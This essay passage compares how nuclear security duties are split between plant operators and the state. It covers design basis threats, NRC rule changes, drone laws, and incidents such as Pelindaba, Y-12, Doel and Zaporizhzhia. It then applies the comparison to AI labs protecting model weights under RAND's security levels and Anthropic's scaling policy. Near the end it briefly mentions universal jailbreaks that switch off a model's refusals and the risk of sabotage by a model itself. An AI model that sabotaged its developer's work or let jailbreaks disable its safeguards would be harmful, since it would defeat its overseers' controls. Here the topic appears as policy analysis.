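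The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's announcement, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, said the plan would replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a performance-based framework focused on credible risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the plan an attempt to save reactor owners money and warned that owners could use it to weaken their defences dramatically.

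Much depends on how strict the site analysis is. The invented reactor would fail an honest analysis, because 45 minutes is longer than 9. A reactor that took a day to overheat after losing all its pumps might pass easily, and the proposal seems partly intended for such designs. The proposal would exempt a plant from most of the physical protection rule if the owner could show, without counting on guards or any other active measure, that attackers could not cause enough damage for a serious release.

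I think a plant that relies solely on the police has a further problem, however quickly they arrive. It has given them the operator's share of the defence. If the attackers are too strong for that police unit, the plant has already used the unit that was supposed to rescue it, and the next force is probably further away.

### Stopping, containing and recovering

Responders have more time to stop a theft than sabotage, because a saboteur succeeds as soon as the equipment is broken, while a thief still has to get out. Suppose the invented site also holds plutonium, and thieves need 9 minutes after detection to reach the vault, 6 to load the material and 5 to drive out. A police patrol that arrives at minute 15 is too late to keep them out of the vault, but it can still close the road so that they cannot leave with the plutonium, which is called containment. The specialist unit that arrives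 at minute 45 then faces a siege. If nobody has closed the road by minute 20, the unit has to chase thieves who have a 25-minute lead.

The state is responsible for pursuing thieves almost regardless of how strong they are. The IAEA points out that the operator may have little authority outside the facility, so the state is likely to have primary responsibility for the off-site response. A private guard, for example, cannot set up roadblocks in the next county. Even three amateurs, well within any design basis threat, therefore become the government's responsibility once they leave the site with the material. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary has an unusual advantage because its officers can both defend the vault and pursue the thieves.

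Trapping attackers inside a reactor building is less useful against saboteurs, because they can go on breaking things. Late help may still matter, since attackers generally have to disable a whole "target set", a combination of safety components, before the reactor is in danger, and even then the release may not be immediate. The Congressional Research Service noted, with reference to the Fukushima accident of 2011, that the containment structure around a reactor cannot completely block a release if the cooling systems are out of action for several hours or longer. Police who arrive 45 minutes into an attack cannot save the pumps, but they may be able to clear the building in time for engineers to connect replacements before radioactive material escapes.

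### What the operator still owes

The operator has to prepare for that second deadline even when it had no duty to defeat the attackers, because the police who take over the fight are not qualified to run the reactor. The IAEA distinguishes a contingency plan, which covers the response of security staff to a malicious act, from an emergency plan, which covers the response to a nuclear or radiological emergency, whatever its cause. After successful sabotage, both plans are in force at once and can conflict. For example, the police commander wants to keep everyone out of a building that may still contain gunmen, while the shift manager needs technicians inside it to cool the fuel.

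The IAEA advises operators and government bodies to set out their roles beforehand in written agreements and to practise them in joint exercises. It recommends that the exercises include both theft and sabotage, within the scope of "the threat assessment or the design basis threat". Only the threat assessment includes attackers too strong for the operator, so a state that draws all its scenarios from the design basis threat can follow this advice without ever practising a handover to a stronger force.

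The NRC's June proposal would also reduce practice. Plants would hold two tactical response drills a year instead of four, and each member of a shift would take part in a force-on-force exercise, a mock assault on the plant, once every three years instead of annually. Each plant would still run at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that plants have mature training programmes and that full exercises take the most resources. That may be right for attacks within the DBT, which guards have rehearsed for decades. The argument is weaker for a plant that wants to hand part of the job to police officers, who have not had that practice.

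American operators have a further duty under 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2) to have strategies to maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core and the spent fuel, and to preserve containment, after explosions or fire have destroyed large areas of the plant. The strategies cover firefighting, limiting damage to the fuel and minimising the release of radioactive material. The duty goes back to an order the NRC issued in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September. It does not depend on who attacked, how many attackers there were or which weapons they used, because the planners assume that the defence has failed and that part of the plant is gone.

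The state remains responsible for stopping an aircraft attack, but since 2009 the aircraft rule, 10 CFR 50.150, has required applicants for new reactors to assess how the impact of a large commercial aircraft would affect their design. The design must include features that keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and keep the spent fuel cooled or its pool intact, with less reliance on action by operating staff. Reactors that were already running did not have to comply.

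This duty is due to lapse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), in force since April, puts an expiry date on the aircraft rule, following a presidential order to review old regulations. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, the rule expires on 8 April 2027, but the NRC can extend it by up to five years after hearing from the public on costs and benefits.

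The NRC gave several reasons. It had never considered the aircraft rule necessary for adequate protection, the legal minimum. Hardened cockpits and better airport security have made hijackings less likely. Applicants must still assess aircraft accidents when they choose a site, and the large-area strategies in 50.155 cover the kinds of fires and explosions a crash would cause.

Commenters objected that 50.155 covers the response after an event, not the design of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conceded that the two rules have "slightly different objectives". I think the difference is larger than that, because the aircraft rule relies on the building itself, whereas 50.155 relies on people finding hoses and pumps in a burning plant. The NRC also accepted that, without the aircraft rule, some existing owners could change features they had included because of it, subject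 to the ordinary process for changing a plant. The practical loss depends on how many designers would have strengthened their buildings anyway, which is hard to know in advance.

### Who may shoot down a drone?

The people close enough to stop a drone often have no legal right to do so. A drone that takes off two kilometres from a reactor and flies at 20 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds. No off-site unit can respond in that time, so only people at the site could bring it down.

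American operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026 (Moltzen 2026, *NRC Records*). Guards can watch a drone and report it, but going further is legally risky. Using equipment that reads a drone's radio signals may breach laws on intercepting communications, jamming is generally illegal, and federal criminal law protects drones as aircraft.

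Congress has allowed state and local police, but not operators, to act against drones. The National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* explains that only federal agencies had explicit authority to shoot down or disrupt drones before Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of a defence bill. Under an interim rule of 6 July 2026, summarised in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), state and local police can detect and track drones and in some cases disable or seize them. This helps a nuclear plant if a trained officer with the right equipment is there.

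Private owners still lack "clear statutory authority" to detect, track or stop drones on their own, according to the findings in two U.S. bills, the House's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (June 2026) and the Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Act*. Senator Tom Cotton's version, CBS News reported, would let certain private operators with federal training and certification act against drones that pose a "credible threat".

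A law allowing guards to jam drones could also raise the upper limit of the design basis threat, because what the NRC expects of guards depends partly on the weapons they may use. As long as guards may not interfere with drones, the NRC has a good reason to leave armed drones to the state. If Congress lets guards use jammers, that reason largely disappears, and the NRC could require operators to use the power they asked for to defend against armed drones.

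Several European governments are moving in the same direction. Since 19 August 2026, an amended French law has let designated operators of vital sites, and approved contractors, neutralise drones that pose an imminent threat or are about to overfly certain prohibited zones. According to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026), a representative of the state must approve a protection plan for the site, and a separate permit must specify the devices, the area and any subcontractors. Officials must also weigh the danger to people and property.

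In amendments filed at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, French legislators disagreed about how much force to delegate to operators. The Socialist group wanted operators to coordinate with the state's representative in the department, so that the state would remain responsible for defence against drones. The left-wing party La France insoumise wanted to restrict operators to non-lethal means. The party reported in its amendment that the government's secretary-general for defence and national security had confirmed in a hearing that "neutralising" a drone could include gunfire. It concluded that the bill would let operators arm private guards, which would be a considerable step because France stations gendarmes at its reactors.

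General Fabien Mandon, the head of the French armed forces, told parliament that operators should have their own equipment so that his forces would not have to cover every exposed site. The head of Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, instead wanted the authorities and the armed forces to stay responsible. Both positions have merit, since the army cannot guard every substation and a grid company has little experience of deciding when to fire over a road.

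*Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues, 2026) reports that countries differ widely. In Germany, countering drones was still a police function in October 2026, though the interior ministry was reviewing how operators could take part. Austria had announced plans for similar powers. Poland had gone further, setting up restricted zones around critical energy sites and authorising designated security units working for the operators to destroy, disable or take over drones that entered them. Even so, two people at transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank told Rugamer and colleagues that operators might hesitate to use such powers until it was clear, perhaps from a court ruling, who would be liable for damage caused by a downed drone.

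## What have exercises, attacks and wars shown about the division?

American nuclear plants regularly have to fight off mock attackers, but the police and soldiers who would deal with stronger attackers face no comparable test. As a result, the public evidence on the operator's duty comes from many exercises and a few real intrusions, while the evidence on the state's duty comes mostly from wars.

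### Mock attacks on American plants

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency ran these exercises in 2025. Inspectors walked the site, studied the guards' positions and used a model of the plant to talk through attacks. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the site's weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers and the guards fought with laser equipment and simulated explosives while a separate shift of guards protected the plant.

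The NRC held 33 exercises in 18 inspections that year. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means that the guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers first destroyed part of it in the simulation. Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. It classed all eight as findings of very low security significance, which is surprisingly mild for a failure to carry out the plant's defence.

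Plants used to fail much more often. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Edwin Lyman (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998 failed, even though their owners had strengthened their defences for the tests. He estimates that five to ten per cent of plants still fail each year. The 2025 results are consistent with that estimate but too few to confirm it. Even if the exercises were a random sample, two failures in 33 would fit a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 20 per cent.

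The mock attackers have the characteristics of the DBT, so a good result is weak evidence of how a site would cope with anyone stronger. The exercises also barely involve outside forces. In the tabletop drills, inspectors discuss the role of local, state and federal police, but the police do not have to drive to the plant, find the guards in the dark or take over command.

Computer security accounted for 41 of the 61 weaknesses that inspectors found at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature, and it will inspect them every three years instead of every two.

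The exercises are about to change. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they blamed for a "win or lose" mindset, and to stop treating a failed exercise as a deficiency in itself. Plant owners could write the scenarios, but the NRC would have to approve them and would choose the targets and attacker capabilities. The staff also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that would cap how many of the DBT's capabilities a scenario may use. They conceded that this could create a perception that exercises do not test the full DBT, a perception that would be accurate unless different exercises covered different capabilities.

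In April the commissioners approved the new wording and the larger role for owners, and went further than the staff had asked. The staff wanted the NRC to run two exercises per inspection. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), it will run one, and after the 2026–2028 cycle it will only observe a single exercise conducted by the owner. Lyman calls this legally dubious because a 2005 law says the Commission "shall conduct" security evaluations with force-on-force exercises at least every three years. He adds that the industry wanted much the same arrangement before September 2001, and the NRC was about to agree when the attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

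The NRC argues in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that 25 years of experience let it concentrate on what matters most and spend about half as much on inspections. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust promptly if performance declines significantly. The staff expect the annual report to stop giving formal outcomes, so the public will find a decline harder to notice, and the two failures in 2025 may be among the last it can count.

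### Break-ins and sabotage within the operator's duty

Real intrusions have exposed failures that a scheduled exercise could easily miss. Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, two groups of armed men cut through the fence at Pelindaba, a research centre near Pretoria. South Africa keeps highly enriched uranium from its dismantled nuclear bombs there, which the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, estimates at about 220 kilograms. The state-owned Nuclear Energy Corporation of South Africa (Necsa) ran the site and its security.

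CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?* reconstructed the raid. One man spent about 20 minutes working his way under the electrified wire. A camera filmed the intruders, but the guards who should have been watching did not report them. Once inside, the men disabled an alarm, cut a communications cable, switched off part of the fence and walked to the emergency control centre. There they met Anton Gerber, who had come to keep his fiancée company on her shift. He fought them until one shot him in the chest. By then the couple had phoned for help, and both groups of intruders fled.

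The security office was three minutes away, but a phone log showed that 24 minutes passed before guards arrived. Necsa's chief executive told CBS it took "a couple of minutes", though he had no exact figure. The delay mattered less than it might have because an off-duty employee happened to be in the room.

People still disagree about what the raiders wanted. South African officials called it a burglary. A confidential report written for Necsa concluded that the men had special training and inside help and probably wanted the uranium, according to people who described it to the Center for Public Integrity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reported that IAEA experts visited at Necsa's request and found "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat". South Africa had to clear the IAEA's statement before publication. The raiders never got near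 the vault, which had further locks, cameras and fences, so the IAEA's finding is compatible with either motive.

South Africa does not publish its DBT, but an operator would normally have to stop a few gunmen helped by an insider. Even the modest American DBT of 1977 included three outsiders and an insider. The failures that night were therefore mostly Necsa's. The state was responsible for finding the culprits, and it did badly. Gerber said investigators did not speak to him for ten months, and about eight years later nobody had faced charges.

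Necsa dismissed two camera operators. The government accepted better security equipment only after the United States offered $8 million towards it and threatened to withhold fuel for a research reactor. Necsa spent another $1.4 million, partly on a new perimeter fence. A reporter from the Center for Public Integrity later visited twice, and guards waved him past fingerprint scanners that were not working.

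In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and defaced the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. The government owns Y-12, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE), supervised the contractors who ran and guarded it. Security at the site cost about $150 million a year.

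The sensors worked, and guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer then silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another, operating a camera that showed the intruders, did not notice them. A fixed camera covering the same area had been out of service for about six months. Guards who heard hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work. The first officer to drive up noticed the activists only when they approached his vehicle and surrendered.

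Y-12 had its own confused division of duties. One contractor managed the alarms and cameras, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials knew repairs were piling up but told the inspectors they could not intervene as long as the contractor had substitute measures in place, such as sending a guard to look. The government was formally responsible for everything at the site, but its officials thought part of the job was no longer theirs, and they kept giving the contractors high ratings.

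The NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the site, and managers made camera repairs a priority. One repaired camera failed again within days. Three years later, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without a comprehensive method for integrating its security systems (*Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex*, 2015, as reported in the watchdog group POGO's article *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*).

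On 5 August 2014, somebody sabotaged the Doel nuclear plant, near Antwerp, without breaking in. They opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes and that repairs would cost about 30 million euros. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor shut down automatically. The operator, Electrabel, was responsible for controlling who could reach the valve, and the state for the criminal investigation, which ended after seven years without identifying a culprit.

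The Belgian regulator required more cameras, a modified badge system and a "four eyes" rule under which employees may enter certain areas only in pairs, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. These measures address the failure well. They also show how much an ordinary insider could do with a valve meant for fires, even at a plant with working fences and guards.

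### Soldiers at Belgian reactors

Belgium later also strengthened the state's part of the defence. On 4 March 2016 the cabinet decided to station a rapid armed response at the nuclear sites. Only the police could provide one, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Verlenging van de overeenkomst voor de beveiliging van de nucleaire sites*, but they did not yet have the staff, so 140 soldiers filled in from the next day.

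This came more than two weeks before the Brussels bombings, though some accounts present it as a reaction to them. The Center for Public Integrity's *Belgium orders immediate security upgrade at its nuclear sites* cited an official who said that the IAEA had suggested the deployment and Electrabel had requested it. An operator that asks for soldiers is admitting that its own arrangements are not enough, which is useful for a government to know when deciding how to divide a site's defence between the operator and the state.

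Belgium found it harder to keep a force at its nuclear plants than to send one. A specialised police unit gradually replaced the soldiers and took over completely at the end of 2022. Four months later the army returned to Doel for a year, partly so that the police could pursue cocaine smugglers at the port, according to The Brussels Times' *Army called in to protect Belgian nuclear plant*. Belgian Defence's *Guarding nuclear sites* records a third deployment, which began in July 2025 at Doel and Tihange and is due to expand to other sites. Guarding the reactors competed with other police work, and assigning the job to "the state" does not settle which task should give way.

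No armed group is publicly known to have tested these forces. They would be of little use against sabotage like that at Doel 4, because soldiers at the gate cannot tell which technician intends to open a valve.

### Drones over the fence

A drone flew over the Doel nuclear plant on 20 December 2014, the day after the Doel 4 reactor restarted. The Brussels Times' *A drone flies over the Doel nuclear power plant* reported that prosecutors confirmed the flight but declined to say more. In November 2025, Electrabel's parent company Engie reported that several drones had flown over Doel for about an hour, with no effect on operations. Drones had also disrupted Belgian airports in the same period.

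The state had the duty to respond, because countering drones was largely a matter for the police and the army. An hour is plenty of time to respond if somebody nearby has the equipment. But the flights are weak evidence about defence against an attack. Police may decline to shoot at an unarmed drone above a reactor, because falling debris and stray bullets could do more harm than the drone. The flights do show that unidentified people could repeatedly fly drones into the airspace, and that the operator could do little except watch and report.

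Armed drones have reached nuclear sites in Ukraine. In February 2025 one pierced the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl and started a fire, although radiation levels outside stayed normal. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The armed forces, not the shelter's owner, had the duty to shoot down military drones, and they were defending the whole country at the time.

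### Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. A Russian armoured column attacked it on the night of 3 March 2022. Energoatom, a state company, operated the plant, and troops of Ukraine's National Guard defended it. Shelling set a training building on fire, but the IAEA reported no release of radioactive material. The Russian army held the plant by morning.

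No operator could have stopped this, and no DBT would sensibly have required an operator to. Defence was the duty of the Ukrainian state, whose army was fighting a much larger invader on several fronts. Under the IAEA's 2009 guide, an invading army of that size probably belonged in the unplanned band.

After the seizure, the attackers used the plant's fences and checkpoints to keep out Ukraine, which owned it, while Ukrainian staff ran the reactors under a Russian commander. The IAEA's division of duties assumes that the operator and the state are on the same side, and it does not cover an attacker who stays and takes over guarding the site.

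The IAEA has no troops, so it responded with rules, observers and negotiation. In the first week of the invasion its director general, Rafael Grossi, named seven "pillars" of nuclear safety and security in wartime, including physically intact facilities, staff free from undue pressure, and power from outside the site. IAEA experts have been at the plant since September 2022. In May 2023 Grossi put further principles to the UN Security Council, though he had no means of enforcing them, including that nobody should attack the plant, fire from it or use it as a base for heavy weapons.

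The plant no longer generates electricity, but it still needs power to cool its fuel. On 25 November 2026 it lost its last external power line, reportedly because of military activity. This was its 28th complete loss of outside power since the war began. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that each side routinely accuses the other of military activity that endangers the site.

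The line remained down for ten days while the IAEA arranged a ninth local ceasefire. According to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), the plant reported having enough diesel for more than ten days and had just received 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reported that the repairs ended the plant's eleven days on emergency generators.

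Nobody has published a finding that defence of the site prevented a disaster. Much of the credit for avoiding one seems to belong to measures that engineers designed for accidents: thick containment buildings, spare generators and the ability to shut reactors down and let the fuel slowly cool. The rest belongs to the staff and to negotiators who persuaded two armies to stop shooting near a power line. A contingency plan written for terrorists would probably have included spare generators without providing for talks between armies.

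### Iranian enrichment sites

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and nuclear facilities at Isfahan. The Iranian state owned the sites and was responsible for defending them, so a clearer division between operator and government would have made no difference. Iran's air defences did not stop the bombers. Iran had built Fordow inside a mountain, which gave it a great deal of "inherent protection", and the United States used its heaviest bunker-busting bombs to overcome that protection.

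The strikes left a risk of theft more than of sabotage. IAEA inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. A state that cannot prevent an air attack still has to track and secure its material afterwards, and outsiders could not confirm that Iran had done so.

### Under-rehearsed or untested?

The attackers in these cases were either weak or very strong. The intruders at Pelindaba and Y-12 and the saboteur at Doel were weak enough that a competent operator should have stopped them, while the attackers in Ukraine and Iran were national armed forces. The state's role exists above all to deal with attackers between these extremes, such as thirty well-armed militia fighters, who would be too strong for most plant guards but should be manageable for a state. None of these cases shows an off-site force confronting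 such a group at a nuclear site.

One reading is that the state's role is sound but has been practised too little. Belgium showed that a government can put soldiers at its reactors within a day of deciding to. Under regular testing, American plants cut their failure rate from 47 per cent in the 1990s to perhaps five or ten per cent now. Similar practice might well help police and soldiers.

The same history also supports the less comfortable reading that nobody has tested whether the state can do its part. Plant guards had approved plans in the 1990s, yet nearly half of the plants failed mock attacks with lasers. Outside responders also have plans. According to Courthouse News, POGO and the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in a petition that operators must show they can defend their plants, while off-site authorities need not. The NRC rejected the petition, answering that other federal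 agencies were responsible for planning the off-site response and considered their plans sufficient, and that it could not compel anyone to take part in a demonstration. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented, arguing that the NRC could at least encourage participation through its requirements for operators.

For the United States, the second reading fits the public record better. The role should be called sound only if there is some evidence that it works, and a discussion around a model of the plant is weak evidence that sheriff's deputies could retake a reactor building. Countries that post armed state forces on site have a stronger case because those forces don't have to travel there, but they also lack a public record against strong attackers.

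A handful of cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. Governments may have foiled plots in secret, and a visible force may deter attackers, who then never appear in any list. Even a few successes would prove little, because a force that loses six fights in ten would still win three in a row about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). The wars do not settle the matter either, because a state that loses a plant to an invading army might still deal competently with thirty gunmen. Governments would learn more from joint exercises than from waiting for another real case, if the exercises deliberately set the attacker above the DBT and outside forces started from their normal stations.

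## Which attackers do AI developers plan to stop?

Nuclear operators receive their design basis threat (DBT) from the state, whereas frontier AI developers mostly write their own. Several publish safety policies explaining how they will protect model weights as their models grow more capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also lists the attackers it does not plan to stop. Such a list serves roughly the same purpose as a reactor's DBT, but the company can change it.

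### RAND's five classes of attacker

Until 2024, officials would have struggled to compare how well developers guarded their weights, because each company described the attackers in its own way and kept much of that description confidential. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offered companies and policymakers a common scale. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier developers and six from national security bodies. They sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and matched each class with a security level (SL) meant to stop it.

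| Class of attacker | Roughly comparable to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person working for several days with up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, who already have attack infrastructure or access to the company | SL3 |
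| Leading cyber-capable institutions on a standard operation | A hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and the resources of a state | SL4 |
| The most capable institutions on a top-priority operation | A thousand specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can belong to more than one. A foreign intelligence service's routine attempt to steal a developer's model weights is in the fourth class, but an attempt that its government has made a top priority is in the fifth. The budget rises tenfold between the third and fourth classes and a hundredfold between the fourth and fifth, so a developer that has reached SL4 may still be far from SL5.

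The researchers also compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, ranging from stolen passwords to bribed employees and tampered hardware. They included a method if somebody had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The published scores are informed opinion rather than measurements, because they are rounded averages and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

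Thieves want weights because training a model costs far more than running a finished one. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those prices are old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. The defender's main advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them harder to take out of the building than the model's design, which an engineer could memorise.

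Each of RAND's levels pairs an attacker with a benchmark set of protective measures, whereas a DBT leaves the operator to design a defence. This makes a level easier to adopt, but a company could carry out every measure and still fail to stop that attacker.

RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It did not work out who should give that help or when. The study covers only what AI companies can do themselves, not government action or plans for limiting harm after a theft. RAND therefore ranks the attackers without saying where a company's responsibility for stopping them ends and someone else's begins.

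### Anthropic's list of May 2025

Anthropic drew such a line for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which bases a model's protection on what the model can do. The company calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL numbers resemble RAND's but belong to a different scale.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL-3 Security Standard applied, among others, to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company had to be "highly protected" against some attackers and put others out of scope:

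| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with novel attacks or a recruited insider |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees whom a state has compromised |
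| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

The NRC leaves attackers out of the American DBT when a private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to defeat them. Anthropic, by contrast, said in 2025 that it excluded some groups because it expected testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. On this view, a government with its own weapons laboratories learns little from a model that mainly helps beginners.

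That reasoning works for weapons but not for everything else a state might do with a stolen model. In the same policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that might call for stronger safeguards, but had not yet decided at what point. The argument for leaving out foreign intelligence services did not apply to one that wanted the weights to break into other people's networks.

The treatment of insiders differs most from nuclear practice. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, which it defined by their access. An engineer who can request an hour on the right server counts as sophisticated, whatever their skill. The company's promise to stop insiders therefore leaves out the employees best placed to take the weights. The American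 DBT, by contrast, has included attackers with an insider's help since 1977.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model. They were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably switches off a model's refusals, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other danger that triggered ASL-3, a model that could automate junior research work, generally did not depend on theft, because the worry was sabotage by the model itself.

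The weak point is the assumption that only the thief would use the stolen model. An employee who posts the weights on the internet gives an unguarded model to anyone with the computers to run it, which is the outcome the company was worried about. Because one employee is enough to cause this, the number who could do it matters much less.

The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. A charitable reading is that the company chose to admit a gap rather than claim a protection it did not have. Publishing the change also allowed outsiders to object. A nuclear operator with the same problem would have had to ask the regulator to take the insider out of the DBT.

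The standard was demanding within its scope. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Its plans included planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices. The standard also required periodic tests in which independent experts play the attacker, the closest equivalent to the force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants. The NRC chooses the targets for those exercises and publishes how many plants fail, whereas Anthropic's testers work for Anthropic, and the policy required it to share the findings only with its own management.

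### Protection against states becomes a recommendation

The 2025 policy did require Anthropic to defend against states if a model could dramatically speed up AI research. The company would then need at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, strong enough to keep states from stealing the weights. Anthropic had not yet written that standard. But it had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so in principle it would have had to meet ASL-4 or stop training and deploying such models.

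Anthropic dropped that structure in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the higher requirements would be very hard for a single company to meet. It quoted RAND's judgement on SL5 to illustrate the difficulty. The company could have defined ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

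Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic will use the industry-wide recommendations to guide its planning but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the weapons models, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For the research models, it has committed to "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April, but it has not committed to stopping states. It also plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, including insiders.

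The argument from competition is persuasive for theft. A government that wants a frontier model can steal from whichever developer is easiest to rob, so if only one company pays for SL4, the thief may just target another. The argument is weaker for a company whose model is clearly ahead, because its rivals have nothing as good to steal. Anthropic partly accepts this. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, it promises to require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and to delay development until it has that argument. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead.

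For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that stealing the weights would not make any team, even one backed by a "top-tier" state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require about SL4 security. RAND designed SL4 to defend against standard operations by capable states, and SL5 to defend against their top-priority operations. Stealing a model that could replace a leading laboratory's entire research staff would obviously be a top priority for such states, so SL4 looks too low for Anthropic's goal.

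The recommendations also make the list of attackers depend on political agreements. Developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", and those inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats. An agreement could therefore shrink the assumed threat even though every party to it could still steal the weights. The IAEA bases the limit on attackers' capability, so an agreement alone would not change it. The recommendations are closer to the American rule on "enemies of the United States", which depends on who the attacker is.

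### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic now describes its defences in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The first two each have an appendix on weight security. Their main chapters cover the harm a model might do or help with, and theft is only one route to that harm.

The second report came out in August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists on rud.is, describes the ASL-3 protections as aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, remain out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

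Anthropic excludes much the same attackers as it did in May 2025, but for a different reason. In 2025 it thought it did not need to stop them, because they would gain too little from the models. By August 2026 it was reporting that it could not stop them, which is close to the NRC's reason for leaving hostile aircraft out of the DBT.

The original reason had also become hard to defend. According to rud.is, tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 showed that it was much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks, and Anthropic restricted it to invited users. Anthropic gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more software around it to block dangerous requests. A thief who copied either model's weights would get the same thing, because the weights don't include that software.

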